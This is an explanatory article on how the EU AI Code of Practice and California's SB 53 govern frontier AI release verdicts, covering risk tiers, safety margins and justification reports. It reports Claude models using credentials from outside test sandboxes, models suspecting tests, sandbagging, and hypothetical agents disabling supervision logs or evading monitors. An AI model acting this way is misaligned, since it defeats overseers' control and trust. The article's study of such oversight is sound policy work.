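# Legally required risk-acceptance statements for frontier AI model releases

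## What a release verdict is and which laws now bear on it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. When a company releases one, it usually publishes a document describing the tests it ran, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it added. The release verdict is the company's conclusion, stated in that document, that the risks permit release. Companies began writing these verdicts voluntarily, but legislation has governed parts of how they reach, record and disclose them since August 2025 in the European Union and since January 2026 in California.

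Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied a typical example on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and refers readers to a longer risk report from August. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left the company less certain. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

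A law could regulate such a statement in several ways. It could require the company to state a conclusion about misalignment, even where the company might prefer to publish only test results and let readers judge. It could define "low" as below a level fixed in advance. It could require reasons or publication, or penalise the company if the statement turned out to be false. A company can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it can publish a verdict without reasons, give a regulator a long justification that the public never sees, or honestly report meeting a standard that it wrote for itself.

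The standard behind a verdict matters because it gives others something specific to dispute. Anthropic's threshold for models that speed up its own AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the company that misalignment risk remained low but rejected its finding on the threshold, pointing to a central estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. They can argue about whether the model reached the threshold because Anthropic set it at a specific number. Critics can't dispute a rating of "low" in the same way unless the developer has said what would count as more than low.

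### Documents and terms

A developer gives its verdict on a particular model in a system card, which some companies call a "model card". The card reports whether the model has crossed thresholds set in the developer's safety framework, a standing document that describes how the developer assesses, limits and accepts severe risks across all its models. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cited two frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. It concluded that the model could help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons but did not reach the next threshold, which concerns novel ones.

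That finding is about capability, meaning what a model is able to do. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the chance. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic described it as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and in a test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities it rediscovered 89.6% of them. The company also ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But propensity is harder to measure than capability because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and the 5.2 models voiced that suspicion more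 often than any other recent Claude model.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against human intent or values. Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but a misaligned model with modest abilities may only misbehave and get caught. People could also lose control of a model with no hostile tendency, for instance by handing over so much work to it that nobody could switch it off in practice.

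A verdict on misalignment therefore needs several kinds of premises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document on which the Opus 5.5 verdict rests, bases its case on eight claims. The first is about capability: Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The next three are about propensity, including the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that testing has missed is "very unlikely". Two more are about safeguards, which Anthropic says would probably stop much of the remaining harm. As models improve, the first claim weakens and the conclusion depends more on the others. According to thezvi, this had already begun with Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic acknowledged stronger covert capabilities but judged that its conclusion still held. A law that required developers to address only capabilities would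 cover the first claim and miss most of the others.

### The European Union: a binding duty and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and three of its articles bear on the release verdict. Article 51 determines which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of them. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), but the provider can contest this. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which spell out how providers can meet duties that the Act states only in general terms.

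Independent experts drafted the resulting Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models. Only the third chapter, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk, and from here on "the Code" means that chapter. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting were already worried about the compute threshold. They explained in a statement, which precedes the text in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had written for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Their proposed remedies included a higher threshold, a quicker way for providers to contest the presumption, and criteria based on capabilities as well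 as compute.

Under the Code, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable; if they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Determining whether the risks are acceptable amounts to a release verdict, though the Code does not call it one. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not use the word "acceptable" or prescribe a formal declaration. The part of EU law that most resembles an obligation to reach a verdict is therefore in the voluntary Code rather than the binding Article 55.

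Article 55(2) of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. It reserves the presumption of conformity for providers that comply with such a standard. Under this device of EU product law, the authorities treat anyone who follows a given text as compliant until there is reason to think otherwise. Some commentators nevertheless describe the benefit of signing a code as a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) follows the Act's more limited wording and calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* likewise describes it as not legally binding and as a means of showing compliance until European standards take effect.

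Signing creates no presumption of compliance, so the Commission can fault a signatory's risk management without first rebutting one. A provider that signs has chosen how it will try to show compliance, but the Commission may still find that it falls short. The Commission does promise signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer.

### Who has signed

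The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separately because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" but acknowledged that part of the Code promotes AI safety. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

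Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either, although absence is weaker evidence than a public refusal. The length of the list is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because a company that builds no model with systemic risk may also sign the chapter.

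A provider that does not sign the Code keeps all its duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must "demonstrate compliance through other means", and it can still sign at any time. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and Bertuzzi noted an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The complaint has some merit, because the Commission has already declared the Code an adequate way to comply, and a company that refuses to sign must persuade it that another way is adequate. But the legal obligation comes from Article 55, which would bind Meta even if the Code did not exist. By not signing, Meta avoids committing to the Code's particular procedure, including the step in which a provider declares the risk acceptable. It could try to show that it had assessed and mitigated its risks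 without making that declaration, but the AI Office might not be satisfied.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is entirely mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as a new baseline for transparency.

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier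 developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside SB 53. The EU's presumption has no revenue threshold, though the Code allows simplified compliance by smaller companies. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the statute's term for risks of mass casualties or very large property damage. A company with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish a summary of its risk assessments, although the ban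 on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to it.

A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so developers don't have to write a second document. However, readers may have trouble telling which passages the law requires and which the company chose to include.

### Two senses of "legally mandated"

Neither the EU nor California requires a release verdict from every developer it regulates. In the EU, every provider of a covered model must manage systemic risk, but a provider takes on the duty to determine that the risk is acceptable only by signing up to it. California requires all large frontier developers to disclose their assessments and the results, whether or not they agree to do so. The legislature set no level of risk above which a model must stay unreleased. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,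 a forum post on the state's AI legislation, Moses (2026) likewise observes that no current California law contains a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explain that the law deliberately leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check the claims. The hope is that legislators will learn enough from the disclosures to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

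California has since added to the scheme without changing that basic choice. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to obtain an audit. Nine days later, an executive order brought forward some of the laws' deadlines and convened experts to propose stronger safety laws. The state's recommendations followed on 18 November. According to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. They are proposals for legislation and are not yet binding.

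The European dates come in part from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code | European Commission |
| 1 August 2025 | News of the Commission's confirmation of the Code and of the first signatories | Bertuzzi |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's rules begin to apply to newly released general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute |
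| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 | Morrison Foerster |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | Future of Life Institute |
| 9 September 2026 | Governor Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mondaq |
| 18 November 2026 | California presents recommendations for further AI safety laws | Varona |

Anthropic's statement on Opus 5.5 came roughly seven weeks after the Commission gained the power to enforce the European rules. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

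## How the EU Code of Practice decides whether risk is acceptable

A developer that signs the Code agrees to decide whether to release a model through a cycle of identifying risks, analyzing them, determining whether they are acceptable and, where necessary, adding safeguards. The Code describes each step in detail but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

The developer sets out its criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It may see the model's test results before it settles those criteria.

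### Identifying the risks

Commitment 2 of the Code covers risk identification. The developer compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes. The developer must also consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and any relevant information it has received from the AI Office.

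It then examines which of these risks are systemic. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread that impact at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Other features also count but aren't required, such as harm that is irreversible or happens too fast for safeguards. A privacy risk that older, weaker models pose to the same degree might not qualify, because it isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

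The Code requires developers to analyse four "specified systemic risks" and decide whether each is acceptable, whatever the result of this analysis: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A developer must do this for loss of control, for example, even if it considers that risk far-fetched for its model.

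For each listed risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. A scenario for loss of control could involve a coding agent that disables the logs its operators use to supervise it. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be appropriate.

### Analysing and estimating each risk

Under Commitment 3, the developer gathers evidence on each risk. Some of it concerns the field as a whole and comes from research literature, incident databases, forecasts or expert interviews. The rest comes from evaluations of the model itself, which can cover its capabilities, propensities, effects and affordances (the tools, access and other circumstances that shape what it can do in use). The developer must use methods that are at least state of the art. It must also do some open-ended testing, since a fixed benchmark measures only the behaviour its designers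 thought to look for.

A low score can mean the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The Code therefore requires serious elicitation, the technical work of drawing out the most a model can do. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it tools like those it will have in ordinary use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

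Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than an earlier model that qualifies as a reference, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. If the search fails, the developer must treat the lack of external testing as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer next models the risk by tracing the pathways from a scenario to harm. For the agent that disables its logs, the developer would need to consider how often such agents can reach the logs, how likely this agent is to interfere with them, how soon a person would notice, and what the agent could do in the meantime. Finally, the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

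The estimate can take several forms. The Code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros. Two developers could therefore both comply with estimates that can't be directly compared, such as a single word and a probability distribution. Developers continue monitoring after release, partly to check whether a risk they accepted has become unacceptable.

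### The acceptance criteria, clause by clause

Measure 4.1 governs how the developer decides whether risk is acceptable. For each risk, the developer must define systemic risk tiers, each corresponding to a level of risk. It must define these tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also use propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.

This choice matters a good deal for loss of control. A developer could define its tier only by the ability to evade human oversight. A model with that ability would then reach the tier even if it had never shown a propensity to use it, while a less able model that kept trying to evade oversight would stay below. If the developer instead required both ability and propensity, the tier would be harder to reach, and the verdict would depend partly on propensity, which is harder to measure than ability.

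Risk estimates are also optional in the definition of a tier, although every developer must produce them in the previous step. The developer must consider them when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, along with everything else it learned from risk identification and analysis. But it can define the limit that the model must not exceed without mentioning the probability of harm.

The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, but its glossary doesn't define "measurable", so it is unclear whether a tier needs a number. A description such as "able to evade a standard monitoring system" could qualify if the developer named a test for deciding whether a model meets it. "Dangerously autonomous" probably wouldn't qualify, because two competent testers might disagree about the same model and have no way to resolve the disagreement.

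At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Otherwise, a developer whose model had passed its highest threshold would have no threshold left to measure the next improvement against. But the rule also means that a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one, and critics may find it hard to tell whether the new tier reflects a real difference in danger or just makes room for the next product.

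A developer may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. Other criteria might be allowed for harm to fundamental rights, since it can depend more on how people use a model than on any capability that a test could measure. Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, so every signatory must define at least one measurable, capability-based tier for it that the model has not reached.

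The developer then describes how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. The Code gives no method for combining the separate judgements, and there is no obvious way to add capability scores together. Probabilities would be easier to combine. For example, if a model carried four independent risks of catastrophe, each with a probability of 1% a year, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would be just under 4%. A developer could accept each risk and still object to the total. The risks may also increase one another, since a model that is good at cyberattacks has more ways to escape control.

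Last, the developer must justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. "Ensures" sets a high standard, but the Code never defines "acceptable". It describes acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, and it requires those criteria to ensure that the risks are acceptable. Because this is circular, the developer needs an independent argument, for example about how much harm a given ability would make possible. The developer gives that argument in its framework, and must also give the AI Office a separate written justification for each model.

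### The safety margin

A developer may not compare a test score directly with a tier. It has to leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk may change.** A model can become more capable after the assessment, for instance when its developer trains it further or gives it better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may have failed to elicit the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have a poor record of accuracy.
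- **The safeguards may fail.** Someone may get around them or switch them off, and the model itself may subvert them.

The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk. An invented example shows how the arithmetic could work. Suppose that a developer tests whether its models can complete tasks while evading oversight, and that its tier for loss of control begins at a success rate of 50%. Past experience suggests that skilled outside testers can get up to 6 percentage points more out of a model than the developer's own staff. The developer also expects better tools and further training to add up to 8 points before its next full assessment. It subtracts both figures from the tier:

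50% − 6 − 8 = 36%

The highest score the developer will accept is therefore 36%. A model that scores 34% passes, because adding the full 14 points would bring it to only 48%. A model that scores 38% could reach 52%, so the developer can't accept the risk as things stand, even though the measured score is well below the tier.

The calculation leaves out the third uncertainty because the developer hasn't yet relied on any safeguards. The 6-point allowance is the least reliable part of the example. It covers testers who don't try hard enough, but a model that recognised the test and held back could hide far more than 6 points. This is more of a danger in tests of oversight evasion than in most others, because hiding an ability from testers is itself a way of evading oversight.

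### Proceeding or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A developer that found a risk unacceptable during training therefore could not avoid the rule by keeping the model for internal work.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, the developer must act before going further. It can withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market. It must then add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination.

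The model that scored 38% would go through this second round. Some safeguards, such as further training that removed the relevant skill, would lower its score. Others, such as software that monitors the model's actions, would leave the score unchanged, because the model would be just as able to evade a standard overseer even though it would now face a better one. The framework therefore needs a rule for models above the ceiling, and the Code requires a developer to describe in general terms which safeguards it would need at each tier.

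Suppose the invented framework allows release above 36% if the monitor catches at least 90% of evasion attempts, after subtracting 5 points to allow for people or models finding a way around it. In the first test the monitor catches 93%, which leaves 88% after the subtraction, so the developer still can't release the model. The developer then improves the monitor until it catches 97%, which leaves 92%. The developer can now release the model, although its score is still 38%.

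Reaching a risk tier under the Code thus changes the argument a developer must make for release, but doesn't necessarily rule release out. Below the tier, the developer argues that the model can't do the harm, whereas above it the argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm. The more the decision depends on safeguards, the more evidence the Code requires for them. Developers must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, including attempts to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) or to train the restrictions away.

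### Forecasting the next tier

In its framework, a developer must also estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts or work done jointly with other companies. The developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

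METR (2025), an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave these forecasts their own heading, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", in a template framework based mainly on the Code. The heading is part of the risk assessment process, alongside the acceptance determination. In its November revision, METR (2025) marked which passages come from items the Code lists by name and which come from the more general duty to describe a developer's processes.

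A developer's forecasts of when its models will reach each risk tier affect whether it can accept the risk. Measure 4.2 requires a developer to act on risks that it can foresee, and one that expects its next training run to cross a tier within months can hardly claim that unacceptable risk was unforeseeable. Past forecasts also affect the safety margin, because the Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties to allow for. If a developer predicted that its models would reach a tier in two years and they got there in six months, its next safety margin should be larger.

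This duty is in some tension with a developer's commercial interests. A developer that gives an early date warns the AI Office that more safeguards will soon be necessary, and may reveal how fast it expects to progress. A wide range of dates is safer for the developer but much less useful to anyone else. The Code limits this vagueness only by requiring developers to give reasons for their estimates.

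### The developer sets its own limit

The procedure's main weakness is that the developer chooses the numbers that determine the outcome. In the invented example, the developer chose the test, the 50% tier and both parts of the margin. Slightly different choices would have changed the result for the same two models.

| Tier begins at | Safety margin | Highest acceptable score | Model at 34% | Model at 38% |
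|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 points | 36% | Passes | Needs safeguards |
| 50% | 10 points | 40% | Passes | Passes |
| 60% | 14 points | 46% | Passes | Passes |
| 50% | 20 points | 30% | Needs safeguards | Needs safeguards |

A developer could defend any row of this table. It could also revise its framework after seeing a score of 38%, because the Code doesn't prohibit changes at that stage. It would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would then know that the developer had moved the tier from 50% to 60%, but the Office would still have to show why 60% was wrong.

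The drafters did not explicitly say why they left the limit to developers, either in the statement by the chairs and vice-chairs or in the Code's recitals, the principles that precede its commitments. The chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" without saying what they were. One constraint may have been the AI Act, since Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk and it would be awkward for a code that spells out existing duties to set one.

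Some of the recitals suggest further reasons not to set a fixed limit. They describe the search for effective safety methods as an evolving challenge, and they favour alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. If the Code had fixed a 50% success rate on a particular test in July 2025, the number would have become meaningless once developers moved to a harder test. Companies also release models in different ways, and an ability that is tolerable in a closely monitored service may not be in a model that anyone can download.

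The final chapter contains no common performance figures either, so the AI Office has no shared numbers for comparing one signatory's risk management with another's.

The procedure may still have value without a common limit. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it might influence expectations in other countries. A developer that has to write down a tier also gives outsiders something specific to challenge, as Anthropic did with its threshold for faster AI research.

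More outside control has support among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert survey published while the Code was still in draft, found that 62% to 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce it. Almost all of them (98%) thought such audits were technically feasible. The paper concluded that regulation should mandate independent oversight. These figures are experts' expectations rather than measured effects of audits, but they show that self-assessment was not the obvious choice at the time.

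The Code only partly addresses this concern. Its external evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the developer, and they could discover that the model with a measured score of 34% really scores 45%. But the Code gives them no role in deciding whether a tier that begins at 50% is too high, so the developer can still be the only one who decides what the independently checked measurements mean.

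The developer's discretion has limits. Its tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and its framework must be state of the art. The recitals also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The AI Office could use these provisions against a developer that set its tier for oversight evasion at 95%, but they would help much less in a dispute over 50% or 60%.

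The standard of comparison also depends partly on the companies. The glossary defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. If every provider were lenient, best practice would be lenient too, and the AI Office would need to find a stricter standard in research that no company had yet adopted.

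### Whether anyone can estimate these risks

A regulator could set a common limit on the probability of catastrophe only if someone could estimate that probability with reasonable confidence. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence is mixed. Models can supply laboratory instructions and help people troubleshoot experiments. But according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the international report found substantial uncertainty about how much these abilities increase real-world risk, because producing such weapons also involves practical obstacles. An evaluator can confirm that a model answers questions about these weapons correctly without knowing how many more attacks would result.

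This uncertainty helps to explain why the Code bases its tiers on capabilities. A developer can measure a success rate on a test today, and another laboratory can try to reproduce it. But a capability is only a proxy for risk. A developer that starts a tier at a 50% success rate assumes some relationship between success on the test and harm in the world, and it may have little evidence for the shape of that relationship, however precise the percentage.

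The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has argued that evaluations of systemic risk need to go beyond traditional capability tests. It proposed two triggers for further evaluation, one based on capabilities and the other on safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests of how safely a model behaves. Only some models would then undergo more rigorous and expensive evaluations. The centre acknowledged that safety benchmarks for the Code's four specified risks, including loss of control, are still in development.

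The proposal would correct a gap in Measure 4.1, which lets a developer leave propensities out of its tiers. But it would depend on the least mature measurements. Requiring a good score on a poor benchmark could encourage developers to train their models to pass it, with little effect on how the models behave elsewhere. For now, the Code accepts rough estimates and relies on the safety margin to cover the error. That approach works if the margin grows with the uncertainty, but a developer that can't say how wrong its estimate might be has no sound basis for choosing a margin of 14 points rather than 30.

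### Marginal-risk clauses

Some safety frameworks also give developers discretion through a marginal-risk clause, which lets them relax their safeguards when other companies' models already pose a comparable risk. The reasoning is that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second model with the same abilities adds little danger, and a careful developer that holds its model back loses customers without protecting anyone.

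The argument works best for misuse, where an attacker needs only one model and will choose whichever is easiest to use. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's model that might escape human control doesn't make a developer's own model less likely to escape, and two such models create two chances of failure. Even for misuse, each company can cite the others as its excuse, so standards can fall across the industry without any company intending it.

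The Code has no general marginal-risk clause, but it allows comparisons with other models in certain places. A developer need not protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. It can also skip some duties, such as external evaluation, for a model that is as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model can come from another company, but only if the developer has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A marginal-risk clause, by contrast, uses a model that a competitor has released despite the danger. The drafters set specific conditions for the comparisons they allowed, which suggests that Measure 4.1 doesn't implicitly allow a broader comparison.

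Signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently, and according to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports the same position and describes the clauses as covering a developer that considers changing its safety approach because competitors have deployed more capable but potentially unsafe models.

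The AI Office accepted that a signatory's framework may contain such a clause but tried to restrict its use. "Exceptional" is a difficult test to apply, though, when rivals regularly release more capable models. Developers could invoke the clause routinely if any such release counts, but few should ever need it if the term covers only much rarer events, such as a competitor releasing a plainly dangerous model with no safeguards.

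*Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), published in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, gives a stricter account. It dates the AI Office's report of the meeting to 3 August. It says a developer must document which competitor's model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out, and that the AI Office may examine this evidence and reject it. Neither of CADE's summaries mentions these conditions, so their exact status is uncertain.

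The legal weight of the AI Office's remarks is also unclear. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in accordance with the office's guidance on the AI Act, but a statement at a taskforce meeting may not count as formal guidance. A developer that invoked a marginal-risk clause would also have to show that its competitor's model was less safe and not merely marketed differently. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office raised this problem at the meeting but has not yet chosen a method for resolving it.

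## What a developer must write to the EU AI Office to justify a release

A signatory explains how it judges risk in general in its safety framework. Under Commitment 7 of the Code, it justifies releasing a particular model in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. Developers write system cards for the public, but they can draw on the same tests for both documents. One Model Report may cover several models if their assessments make sense only together, and small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

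### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", covers the release decision. The developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to release the model.

A bare statement that risk is low would therefore fall short. It is less clear how much more the developer has to write, because the Code doesn't define "detailed". One recital says only that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers keep discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Her example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused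 a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, reasoning that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena finds this defensible because it guards against missing a real capability, but she complains that the card presents a choice about which kind of error to prefer as if it were any other technical detail.

She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such choices, and that developers classify each of their decisions under it. The AI Office could then compare companies and spot outliers, but it would still have to decide whether each justification was good enough.

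In its account of the decision, the developer must state whether governments or other external actors had a part in it, and whether and how independent evaluators did. If the evaluators objected and the company released the model anyway, an honest account would have to include that.

The account also depends on how the company assigns responsibilities internally, which Commitment 8 covers. A larger signatory can comply by giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this allocation as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying. Measure 7.2 doesn't explicitly require the developer to name the people who decided or to record who disagreed. A sentence saying a safety committee reviewed the evidence and approved the release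 might be enough, although the developer must separately keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks.

### Two justifications for an invented model

The invented coding agent from the previous section can show the difference between a weak justification and a strong one. Call it Heron. It scored above its developer's ceiling on a test of oversight evasion, so its release depended on the improved monitor. A weak justification might read:

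> Heron underwent extensive testing for loss of control. It scored 38% on the oversight-evasion test, and monitoring caught 97% of evasion attempts. The company considers the remaining risk low and consistent with its framework. It will continue to monitor Heron and act if the risk changes.

Every sentence could be true. But the AI Office couldn't tell from it why a score above the ceiling is tolerable, how far the conclusion depends on the monitor, or what would count as a change in the risk. A stronger version, also invented, might read:

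> Heron's score of 38% exceeds the ceiling of 36%, so the company does not claim that Heron is unable to evade oversight. The case for release rests on the monitor, which caught 970 of 1,000 attempts that outside evaluators devised. After a 5-point deduction for possible circumvention, the rate is 92%, above the 90% that the framework requires. The company assumes that Heron behaves in ordinary use as it did in testing. The justification would no longer hold if the monitor caught fewer than 95% of attempts in a monthly retest, if customers ran Heron where the monitor cannot see its actions, or if Heron proved more likely to evade oversight when it did not suspect a test. The evaluators recommended a ban on unmonitored use, and the chief risk officer withheld approval until the head of product agreed to the ban.

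The 95% limit follows from the framework, since 95 minus 5 is 90. With 1,000 attempts, the sampling error on a measured rate of 97% is about one percentage point either way, so the true rate on attempts of this kind is probably above 95%. With 100 attempts, the error would be around three points, and the developer couldn't be confident that the true rate was above 95%.

An ordinary system card can stop at the first version's verdict. The second version's conditions commit the developer to something it can check later. If a retest gives 93%, the developer can't easily argue that nothing important has changed, because it has already written down 95% as the limit. The last condition also states an assumption about propensity, that Heron doesn't behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching. The first version depends on the same assumption but never mentions it.

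Each specific condition commits the developer to reopening the case if it is met, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vaguer phrase such as "if Heron's risk profile changes materially". The Code requires conditions that are reasonably foreseeable but doesn't specify how exact they must be.

### The evidence behind the argument

Measures 7.1, 7.3 and 7.4 cover the evidence that must accompany the justification. The developer must describe the model's capabilities and propensities, and how they differ from those of the developer's other models. It must also supply or link to the model specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. This record of the developer's intentions helps the AI Office judge misalignment, because an odd test result could be a fault or a design decision.

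The description must cover the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This matters for loss of control because a misaligned model that helps test its successor could hide the successor's faults.

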